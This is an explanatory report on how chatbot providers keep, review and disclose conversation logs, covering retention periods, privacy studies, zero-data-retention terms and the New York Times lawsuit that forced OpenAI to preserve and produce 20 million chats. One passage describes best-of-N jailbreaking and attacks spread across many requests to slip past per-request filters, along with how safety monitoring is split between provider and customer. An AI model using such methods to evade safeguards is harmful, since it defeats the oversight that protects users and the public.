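# How chatbot conversation logs are kept, secured and disclosed when breached

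## What a conversation log contains and who keeps copies

When someone uses an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, the company that runs the service (the provider) stores a conversation log. The log contains what the user typed, what the chatbot replied, any uploaded files, and technical details such as the time, the device and the account.

Many logs contain conversations about medical, legal, financial or emotional matters. Providers keep them so that users can return to old chats, engineers can improve the models, and staff can look for misuse or signs of violence and self-harm. But outsiders can steal stored logs, and police and courts can demand them. Once a provider deletes a log, it can no longer leak, but nobody can use it to work out what a dangerous user was planning. Most disputes over how long to keep logs, how to guard them and whom to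 tell after a leak arise from this conflict.

### From the screen to deletion

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her employer because she needs six weeks off for depression treatment. She attaches her doctor's letter and mentions in passing that her manager drinks.

Her message travels to the provider's servers, where software combines it with anything else the model needs to answer. The model retains nothing between answers. It can draw on earlier exchanges only because the application around it stores the text and feeds it back in, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association. The system may also look up saved facts about her and work through intermediate steps she never sees, and those steps may be logged too. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a legal study of five chatbot services, Christakis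 (2026) counts the following as interaction data: prompts and replies, uploads, voice recordings, IP address, rough location, stored memories, and the flags that safety software attaches to a conversation.

The most visible copy of a conversation is the chat history, which lets users reopen the conversation and continue it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a chat until the user deletes it, whether or not the user archives it. An uploaded file, such as a doctor's letter, may be stored in a separate file library, where the user can use it in other chats.

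Memory stores a summary of the user so that later answers fit their circumstances. OpenAI says a background process, which it calls dreaming, builds this summary from many past chats. Users seldom ask for an entry to be saved. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries from ChatGPT's older memory feature, taken from chat histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In under 5% of cases, the user's preceding message contained a phrase such as "remember this". The paper also argues that memory records passing symptoms as permanent traits and so raises the privacy risk, but its counts support this only in part. Health information appeared in 41% of memory entries and 21% of conversations, but the share rated high or extreme risk was about 3.6% in both. Stigmatized conditions made up 4.7% of the health entries in memory and 8.1% of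 the health conversations.

The provider also keeps text to monitor for abuse. A "temporary" ChatGPT conversation stays out of history and memory, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. People read some conversations. OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, fix a fault, handle legal matters, or improve its models if the user has not opted out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that reviewers rate replies and suggest better ones, and that Google disconnects the chat from the user's account before an outside contractor sees it. Disconnecting the account does not by itself remove identifying details from the chat, such as a doctor's name in a pasted letter.

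The conversation may also enter a training set, the text used to train a future model. King, Klyman and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of six large US developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) and found that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Christakis found that even after a ChatGPT or Grok user opts out, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can override the opt-out for that conversation.

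Backups also hold copies, as do the systems of vendors that host content, label it or check it for safety. Connected tools, such as an email account or a calendar, receive whatever data a task requires.

Each of these copies has a retention period, the time a provider keeps a record before deleting it or removing its link to a person. Deletion affects each copy differently, though it looks like a single act to the user.

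| Copy | What happens when the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| Chat history | OpenAI removes it from view at once and schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties |
| Separately saved file | It stays until the user deletes the file as well (OpenAI) |
| Memory | Gemini stops drawing on that chat; facts that the user told it to save remain (Google) |
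| Abuse-monitoring store | OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security reasons |
| Human-review queue and reviewing vendors | Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years |
| Training set | OpenAI exempts chats that it has already de-identified and detached from the account; a finished model stays as it is |
| Backups | OpenAI may hold a business customer's deleted library file for up to 30 more days |
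| Connected tools | Each app keeps what it received, under its own policy (Google) |

OpenAI says that conversations which used a tool's data keep that data after the user disconnects the tool. Some applications also store past text as embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find related passages. Zweifel-Keegan warns that personal information in this form is hard to delete. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, points out that companies hold fuller and more lasting histories than users can see.

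### What people disclose

Participants in that study often described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the exchange felt private and free of judgment. Some users also believe that the law protects them. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some thought that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered these chats as it covers talks with a therapist, which it generally does not. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common this mistake is.

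The best evidence of how much personal information logs contain comes from donated chat histories. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to label 1.24 million ChatGPT messages from the same four countries and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Work and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, and mood or mental state about an eighth. Few users stated their age or gender outright. The median user first disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their messages, and disclosures then continued at a fairly steady rate.

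Zaman and Hoque classed 21.3% of 179,057 conversations from this pool of donors as containing personal health data. The largest part of this broad category is ages, genders and occupations that users gave as background to a health or fitness question, followed by diets and workouts. The 3.6% of all conversations rated high or extreme risk, over 6,000, are more worrying because users in them named a hospital or doctor, for instance, or gave a patient number. All the donors were paid recruits from an online work platform, so the percentages may not apply to chatbot users in general.

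Search engines have collected intimate queries for decades, but Christakis considers what people disclose to chatbots different in kind. In Christakis's example, a person who searches for "symptoms headache nausea" discloses a concern. The same person talking to a chatbot may add that the symptoms have lasted three weeks, that they are terrified, that they have not told their wife because her mother is ill, and that they cannot afford a specialist until next month. Christakis also says that the chatbot's warm, attentive manner leads people to disclose more than they would to a search engine.

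A direct comparison of chats with search and YouTube histories gave more mixed results. Zaman and Garimella had all three for 212 Indian users and asked a model to guess each person's traits from each source. They scored the guesses by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases. Chats did best for age (0.54, against 0.49 for the next best source) and education (0.78 against 0.73). Google searches did slightly better than chats for gender, and YouTube searches did clearly better for religion (0.83 against 0.71). Chat logs are therefore about as revealing as search logs for sorting people into categories. The test did not measure how much a stranger learns by reading the text, which is the subject of Christakis's argument.

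Emails can be as long and candid as chatbot conversations, but an email provider carries messages between people, whereas a chatbot provider is a party to the conversation because its software writes the replies. Both kinds of record contain other people's secrets. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that users paste personal data into chatbots when drafting emails, and confidential source code when they want an error fixed. Voice modes can also pick up bystanders. People mentioned in a conversation, such as a manager whose drinking a user describes, never agreed to appear in the log and have no way of knowing that they do.

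A log also lets a reader infer things the user never said. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person, with instructions to be guarded, while another played the chatbot. A separate model then tried to reconstruct 21 attributes from the conversation alone. It could infer between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Longer conversations did not reveal markedly more. The conversations were synthetic, and a model that has just read a profile may reveal details a real person would withhold. However, Wang and colleagues found a similar overall volume of disclosure in real counselling transcripts.

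Inference matters most for de-identification, which means removing or replacing the details that point to a person. Providers rely on it when they keep chats past deletion or share them with researchers. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a user stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used a model to predict users' country, gender and age group from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always choosing the most common answer. The country score was partly due to language, since Portuguese made Brazilian users easy to place. The model also mistook almost half of the women for men and identified nobody aged 45 or over. A user's country and gender are far from enough to name her. But a de-identified log is still a record about someone, and a colleague or relative may recognize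 who wrote the remaining text.

### How conversations leave the provider

The second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, June 2026) describes four ways a conversation can get out. The provider may refer it to the police if software, and then a human reviewer, judge it alarming, under emergency disclosure rules that date from the era of email and messaging. A government may compel the provider to hand it over with a subpoena, court order or warrant, and may first require the provider to preserve it even if the user deletes it. An opponent in a lawsuit, even an ordinary divorce, may obtain it through civil discovery, in which the parties gather evidence from each other and from outsiders. A breach may also expose it. Christakis's central finding is that the features that make a chatbot useful, such as history, memory and connected tools, also create the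 record on which all four routes depend. This is less true of police referral, because a provider can scan and flag a message within minutes of its arrival, however soon it deletes the text. Known use in court is still modest. A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, TechSpot (2026) reported, and some chats reach court through a search of the user's phone, without the provider's help.

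Data is exposed when outsiders could read it, whether or not anyone is known to have done so. A breach is unauthorized access to personal data, or its unauthorized acquisition or disclosure, though the exact definition varies by law. News reports often treat the two terms as equivalent. If a provider leaves a database open to the internet for a week, that is an exposure, but whether it is also a breach may depend on whether someone looked at the data and whether the provider's access records are good enough to tell.

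Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, and it comes in two forms. With encryption in storage, the provider scrambles its disks and holds the key. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but an intruder with a stolen staff login may be able to read everything, and the provider can still hand over readable data under a warrant. The other form is designed so that even the provider can't read the data. This is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app because some computer has to read the prompt in order to reply. The main solution so far is to process the prompt inside hardware designed to prevent its operator from seeing the data.

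### How much a provider holds

The other protection is to store less. Data minimization means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose for which the company collected it. King and colleagues argue that the demand for training text pushes developers to go against both principles, because a chat that the provider needed for ten minutes to help with a letter becomes worth keeping for years. The strictest form of minimization is zero data retention, offered mostly to business customers, under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering, though the exceptions vary.

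A hypothetical calculation shows how much the retention period matters. A provider receives 100 million conversations a day and keeps each one for 30 days. Once the service has run for a month, it holds

100 million × 30 = 3 billion conversations

at any time. If it keeps each one for five years, or 1,825 days, the store eventually levels off at about 183 billion, 61 times as many. The gap between the two periods is a realistic one: Christakis reports that a Claude user who allows training on their chats moves from the shorter to the longer.

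Having 61 times as many records does not necessarily make a breach 61 times as harmful. The calculation counts a request for a soup recipe the same as the letter about depression. It also leaves out the chance of a breach, and a poorly guarded store of 3 billion conversations may be more likely to leak than a well-guarded store of 183 billion. It does not account for users deleting their own chats, which would shrink the five-year store more than the 30-day one because users have more time to do it. The calculation also understates the harm in one way, because people keep disclosing things throughout their histories. A five-year store therefore holds more about each person, and whoever obtains it can read the letter about depression alongside everything its author asked in the years that followed.

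## How long five chatbot providers keep conversations

The most common figure in chatbot providers' retention rules is 30 days, which is usually how long deletion takes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok, each say they remove a consumer's chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. A chat the user never deletes can stay for as long as the account exists. Google automatically deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, does not state a specific period.

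The consumer figures in the table come from OpenAI's ChatGPT help page as of November 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026, Google's Gemini privacy pages as of May 2026, xAI's FAQ for Grok users (2025), and DeepSeek's privacy policy of February 2025. The xAI FAQ is old, but ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' legal terms, shows the same 30-day clause in xAI's privacy policy of May 2026.

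Business customers often use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it prompts. The terms for these customers come from OpenAI's developer documentation (November 2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (June 2026), Google's page for its Workspace office software (April 2025) and ConductAtlas's copy of xAI's enterprise terms. A dash means none of these documents gives a retention period.

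| Service | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Chats used for training | Human-reviewed chats | Flagged conversations and safety scores | Business and API terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Nov 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Up to 30 days | – | – | Longer for security reasons, no limit given | API logs up to 30 days; zero data retention on approval |
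| Claude (July 2026) | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Consumers –; business plans 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified | – | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | API 30 days; zero data retention by agreement, with limits for the strongest models |
| Gemini (May 2026) | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit by choice | Gone from the account; reviewed copies stay | 72 hours | – | Up to 3 years, even after deletion | Longer to prevent abuse, no limit given | Gemini app on Workspace accounts up to 18 months |
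| Grok (May 2025) | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | – | – | Longer for safety reasons, no limit given | Gone within 30 days of the session's end, with exceptions |
| DeepSeek (Feb 2025) | While the account exists | – | – | – | – | – | – |

### When the count starts

Suppose the woman who wanted help with her letter about depression treatment sent it to a chatbot on January 1, 2026 and deleted the chat on February 1. On ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, the text should be gone by March 3 unless an exception applies. On Gemini, the chat disappears from her account, but if a human reviewer has already read it, Google may keep the reviewed copy until about the start of 2029. DeepSeek lets her delete her chat history in the settings, but the Tom's Guide article *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them* warns that the company's policy does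 not guarantee the data will ever be deleted.

If she forgets about the chat, Gemini deletes it around July 2027. The other four services still have it then, along with everything else she has asked since. King and colleagues, who found that some US developers keep chats indefinitely, treat this as a security risk.

The exceptions to deletion are broad. OpenAI and xAI have much the same ones, for security, legal duties and chats that are already de-identified. The legal exception had a large effect in 2025, when a court order in a copyright lawsuit suspended OpenAI's normal deletion of ChatGPT conversations.

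OpenAI and xAI may keep a temporary chat on ChatGPT or Grok for 30 days, which is as long as they may keep an ordinary chat that the user deletes as soon as it ends. Temporary chats are exempt from training, however, and the user doesn't have to remember to delete them. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and does the same with every chat if the user turns off a setting called Keep Activity. But if the user sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, including any files in them, and keeps whatever its reviewers read for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data attached to feedback for five years.

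Businesses using an API get automatic deletion by default, while consumers using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok have to request it, either chat by chat or all at once. Anthropic's 30-day period for API data starts when it receives a prompt or generates a reply; under xAI's enterprise terms, it starts when the session ends. OpenAI keeps the content of ordinary API requests in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

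### How training choices affect storage

Anthropic is the provider whose training setting changes how long it stores text. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep an additional, de-identified copy of their chats in its training systems for up to five years. Christakis describes this as a move from 30 days to five years. Both figures match Anthropic's own page, but the 30 days are the time Anthropic takes to clear a deleted chat from its servers. An undeleted chat stays in the user's history under either setting.

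Christakis reports that deleting a conversation or an account overrides the five-year period. Anthropic says that it will not train future models on a deleted chat, but it cannot remove the chat from a finished model and does not remove it from a training run already under way. The setting also covers old chats that the user resumes, so asking one more question in a conversation from 2024 can bring it under the five-year rule.

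Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only when users sent feedback. It then switched training on by default, and existing users saw the setting in new terms that they had to accept by September 28. Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs among the five services, but objects that a user who agrees to "help improve" Claude may not notice that they are also agreeing to longer storage. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to justify how long they keep personal data and requires consent to be specific. Christakis recommends that the retention period not depend on the training choice at all. Separating the two completely would be hard, since a company cannot train on text it no longer has, but that doesn't mean it must keep the text for five years.

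Google links training to chat history. When Keep Activity is on, Gemini saves the user's chats and Google may train on them. Turning it off stops Google from training on future chats, but the user also loses the saved history and cannot return to a conversation a week later. Christakis thinks this pushes people to accept training just so they can continue conversations about a long project or a health question. Christakis prefers ChatGPT's approach, which lets users turn training off and keep their history.

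Separating the training opt-out from chat storage is better for convenience and for control over training, but it is less clear whether it is better for security. A Gemini user who turns Keep Activity off leaves about three days of chats that a thief could steal, plus any that reviewers have kept. A ChatGPT user who opts out of training still has their whole undeleted history stored. The opt-out limits how the provider may use those chats but doesn't make them less likely to leak.

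### Copies that outlast deletion

Google's three-year period for reviewed chats also covers related data such as language, device type and location. Google says it does not delete this material when users delete their other activity because the material is no longer connected to their accounts. Disconnecting a chat protects the user from a curious reviewer, but it also prevents the user from deleting the chat.

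Users cannot tell whether a reviewer has read their chats. Google says that reviewers read a subset of chats, and Christakis found that none of the five providers lets users predict with any precision whether a given conversation will be reviewed. Turning Keep Activity off stops review aimed at improving Google's services, but Google's reviewers may still read chats for safety. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis calls the warning unusually candid, but adds that a company cannot pass its legal duties on to users by telling them to be careful.

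Anthropic has the longest published retention period for safety records. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores, which are numbers the software assigns when it checks a conversation, for up to seven. Christakis explains that the scores indicate why the software flagged a chat without containing the chat itself, and that engineers use them to see whether a filter is triggering more or less often. If Anthropic kept both for the maximum time, then for the last five years it would have a record that someone had set off a safety filter but no conversation to show whether the filter was right. Anthropic's retention pages list no shorter period for chats flagged by mistake.

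Ranking the providers by these numbers would be misleading, because not all of them disclose their longer retention periods. OpenAI, Google and xAI also keep some material longer for security or safety, so that they can investigate misuse, but they do not say how long. Anthropic's row in the table looks worse partly because Anthropic gives a figure, which is two years for flagged text. Its users can plan around that period, while ChatGPT users cannot tell when OpenAI will delete a conversation it has kept for "security".

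### Zero data retention for businesses

Only some businesses qualify for zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises it to eligible API customers who apply, and leaves their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs.

The promise has many exceptions, which OpenAI lists in its developer documentation. It does not cover features whose purpose is storage, such as saved conversations, uploaded files and large jobs that run in batches. A clinic could have zero data retention switched on and still leave a patient's file on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it. Some features that the promise does cover hold data for a short time:

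- about ten minutes for a reply that the model prepares in the background
- an hour for spoken replies
- up to 24 hours for encrypted intermediate results, which save the model from processing the same text twice.

OpenAI also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such images. If the model uses another company's tool, that company follows its own rules for keeping the data it receives.

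In June 2026, a dispute began over whether providers could safely offer zero data retention for their most capable models. On June 9, Anthropic withdrew it for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect this pattern. Anthropic says espionage and extortion campaigns are also spread over many requests.

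Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the retention requirement had kept banks, health care providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use inside the company. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps the records on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across the records, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of any alert. After talking to more than 100 enterprise customers, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account.

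Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November 2026, still sets 30 days as the default minimum retention period for every Fable and Mythos model, so Willing's headline overstates the change. Eligible customers may use the Fable models without retention, mainly for internal business applications, for a limited time while Anthropic introduces the new system. Anthropic can withdraw this exception, and it does not cover the Mythos models, which Anthropic gives only to approved partners.

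Both new systems move the stored conversations to the customer. This limits the damage from a break-in at the provider, which would otherwise hold records from thousands of companies in one place, but each customer has to secure its own store. OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts themselves and choose whether to share the text. That should work well when a criminal has stolen a customer's login, which Anthropic says has happened, because the customer also wants to uncover the misuse. But if the customer is the one misusing the model, it controls the evidence, and the provider has to decide what to do from the alert alone.

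After written notice, OpenAI can exclude particular models from a customer's zero data retention. It may then keep conversations that its software flags, and staff may read them, under an arrangement called Safety Retention. OpenAI reserves this arrangement for investigating or preventing severe risks. Under a milder arrangement, it stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and bars people from reviewing them unless the law requires it. This exception suggests that OpenAI could read the logs if it had to.

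How long Google keeps Workspace customers' chats depends on the product. In April 2025, Google said that the Gemini assistant built into Workspace did not save prompts or replies after a session. The separate Gemini app saved them for up to 18 months, even for the same employer's accounts. Google did not let reviewers read chats from either product, and it did not train its models on them.

### What researchers and regulators have checked

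Nearly everything above comes from the companies' own statements. Christakis compared such statements systematically, as did King and colleagues, who studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these six companies account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. King and colleagues took each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect the terms shown to users at sign-up. They then coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mostly from California's privacy law.

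King and colleagues found that OpenAI alone spread its rules over at least six documents. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Most companies' policies allowed training on chats unless the user opted out, and some offered no opt-out. The policies they coded predate Anthropic's switch to training by default, though the researchers took account of the change before publication. They left out start-ups and foreign companies, so Grok and DeepSeek are missing.

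Christakis covered Grok, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and looked at settings screens and warnings as well as policies. All the material dates from February 1 to 23, 2026. The study covers only adults typing into the consumer versions, so it excludes business accounts, voice conversations and assistants built into other software, such as Microsoft's Copilot. Where a provider's pages were unclear, Christakis recorded that as a finding instead of guessing. There were many such gaps on retention, including that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek gave no clear period for keeping chats that people had reviewed.

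The two studies agree where they overlap, which is good evidence of what the companies promise. Neither can show whether a deleted chat disappears on day 30, and Christakis says the study is not an audit. A case from July 2026 shows that software can behave very differently from what a reader of the terms would expect. *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (Axios, 2026) reports that a coding tool called Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data during a test task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. The chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. Testers could measure the upload because the data left their own computer, but they have no similar way to check the deletion.

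The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the results of three years' work with the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Investigators interviewed OpenAI employees, some of them at its San Francisco headquarters, obtained detailed written answers from the company, and tested ChatGPT in their own laboratory from November 2023 to May 2024. They examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the inquiry began.

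The commissioners found that OpenAI had released these models before it had a final, formal policy on how long to keep personal information and when to delete it. They also found that OpenAI had once tied chat history to consent for training, so ChatGPT users who refused training lost their history, much as Gemini users do today.

OpenAI made commitments in response but disputed many of the conclusions, arguing that it already complied with Canadian law in most respects. It also described new measures, which apply only to later models. The commissioners considered whether those measures were adequate but did not investigate the later models. Their findings are strong evidence about ChatGPT's first years but much weaker about OpenAI's practice in late 2026.

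### Which employees can read conversations

A provider's employees could read a conversation for as long as the provider keeps it. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it for their work, trains them in privacy and security, and logs every time someone opens user content. xAI says a limited number of authorized staff may review Grok chats for purposes such as improving its models and investigating misuse.

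Anthropic describes the tightest controls, for data it began keeping in June 2026 from business customers who previously had zero data retention. By default, no employee can read these conversations. If the safety software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic makes these promises only to those customers, so people with ordinary Claude accounts cannot assume the same rules apply.

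Outsiders can check very little of what providers say about how they handle conversations. For example, a university team might discuss unpublished work with a chatbot, and the provider might later announce a very similar discovery. The team would have little way to check the provider's claims that its own scientists cannot open users' chats and that it did not train the model on them.

Both statements may be true, since two groups working on the same problem can make the same discovery independently. But the team cannot test them. To confirm that the provider's scientists could not read the team's chats, it would need the provider's list of who has access, the access logs, and some assurance that the logs are complete. The statement about training is also hard to check. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, allow training on chats when the setting is on, so an outside reviewer would have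 to establish which kind of account the team used, whether the setting was on, and which conversations went into the model.

Christakis recommends that providers tell users when a conversation goes to a human reviewer, or at least give them a log showing which kinds of staff have had access. Anthropic offers access logs to some business customers. The university team could use such a log to check whether anyone had opened its conversations, but it would have to trust the provider to record every access.

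## The lawsuit that made OpenAI preserve and hand over conversations

A court can override a provider's retention period. On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and other products. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar suits, and the federal courts combined many of them in Manhattan under Judge Sidney Stein. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and a party that loses before her can take its objections to Stein.

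The news organizations complain that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT repeats articles to users, either because the model has memorized them ("regurgitation") or because the software has just fetched the web page. Evidence of this repetition is in the conversation logs of people who have nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. That defense also depends partly on what people do with ChatGPT.

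### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the news organizations asked Wang to make OpenAI keep its logs. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without an order. In an *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

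In a blog post that June, OpenAI told customers that the order covered free and paid consumer accounts and ordinary API traffic. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or API customers with zero data retention. Consumer accounts were covered even if people had used temporary chats to avoid leaving a record.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that preserving them disregarded users' privacy. In an *Order* of May 16, 2025, Wang replied with a hypothetical she had first raised in January, in which a user finds a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. If such users delete more often than others, a sample of the surviving chats will understate the copying.

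The statistical point is sound, but nobody had yet shown that deleted chats differed from the rest. Wang treated that as an open question and invited both sides to propose ways to answer it. OpenAI later searched a sample of its recent logs under a court order, but the result is redacted in the public version of the plaintiffs' 2026 sanctions motion.

In June, Stein kept the preservation duty in place, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). The general duty ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, and OpenAI resumed its normal 30-day deletion for new data. It kept the chats it had already set aside, so a conversation that a user deleted in July might still have existed in November.

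### Choosing a sample

By then the parties were also disputing which logs the plaintiffs could see. OpenAI compresses older conversations and moves them to offline storage, where software can read details such as the date but not the text. OpenAI said it would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentioned The New York Times. The parties agreed to use a sample instead.

The news organizations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. They asked the court for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's 20 million. In August, the news organizations chose the conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, so the sample was at most 0.2% of them. The often-quoted figure of about 0.5% would imply that OpenAI held only 4 billion.

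Even so, the sample was large enough to estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles. The plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain their material. In 20 million conversations, that gives

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200

at the low end and 1,200 at the high end. With an expected count of 200, chance alone would typically move the result by about 14 (the square root of 200), or 7%. That is precise enough for an overall rate. It is much less precise for individual publishers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 17 media organizations joined the later sanctions motion, and 200 conversations divided among them would be about a dozen each.

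The same estimate means that for every conversation containing an article, the sample holds roughly 17,000 to 100,000 conversations without one. OpenAI relied on this ratio when the plaintiffs demanded all 20 million conversations in October. In a brief to Stein that December, OpenAI (2025) described a narrower method it had proposed. OpenAI would use search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in an article, and hand over the conversations it found. The parties would run classifiers, software that sorts conversations by type, on the rest so that lawyers could learn how people use ChatGPT without reading their chats.

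This would have kept most people in the sample from having their conversations handed over. But word matching can miss a close paraphrase, and the plaintiffs would have had to rely on searches run by the company they were suing. They also objected that the process could reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI replied that both sides had already used these methods elsewhere in the case without raising that concern.

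### Why the judges ordered all 20 million

On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, which her *Order* described as retained, anonymized consumer logs. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), it warned that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations without first narrowing them for relevance. It said that courts do not let plaintiffs in suits against Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The news organizations replied that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

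The Gmail comparison fits the prompts in each log much better than the replies. Users write their own prompts, as they do their emails, but OpenAI's software wrote the replies that the plaintiffs say contain their articles. The replies are therefore evidence of what OpenAI's product did, though a reply is often hard to understand without its prompt.

Wang denied reconsideration in early December. She reasoned that conversations containing copied articles were relevant to the plaintiffs' claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defense. If OpenAI wants to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news, the plaintiffs can examine those uses. She considered the privacy interests sincere but found that three safeguards kept the burden small:

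- the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million
- OpenAI's removal of identifying details
- a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it.

She also looked to music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the court ordered the company to produce a sample of 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample and that the judge in that case therefore never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for everything.

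OpenAI then took its objection to Stein, who could overturn Wang's rulings only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law. On January 5, 2026, he upheld them. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

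OpenAI's strongest precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about thousands of wiretapped phone calls. The court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations, because the recordings included hundreds of innocent people. As Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains, Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally. ChatGPT users gave their text to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep it.

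That distinction explains why users have a weaker privacy claim than people whose phones the government tapped. It does less to justify disclosing a stranger's conversation about depression in a dispute over news articles, because a lawfully collected record can include material irrelevant to the case.

OpenAI also complained of a double standard. Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own logs from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that used OpenAI's models, after the newspaper's lawyers argued that they contained journalists' confidential work. Only OpenAI argued for the people whose conversations were in the sample, and it had its own reasons for keeping the logs out of evidence.

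### Whether de-identification and a protective order are enough

OpenAI's process removes names, contact information and identifying numbers. According to two sworn statements OpenAI filed, the process is not designed to remove private details that do not directly identify someone, such as a medical condition, a trading strategy or confidential source code. It should remove the doctor's name from the letter about depression treatment, but could keep the details about the six weeks of leave and the manager's drinking. A competitor could benefit from source code or a trading strategy without knowing whose it was.

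In August 2006, AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users after replacing their names with numbers, and two Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. This is the best-known example of tracing people from text they typed, and OpenAI cited it in its objection. It proves that tracing is possible, but one identification is little evidence of how many other users could have been found.

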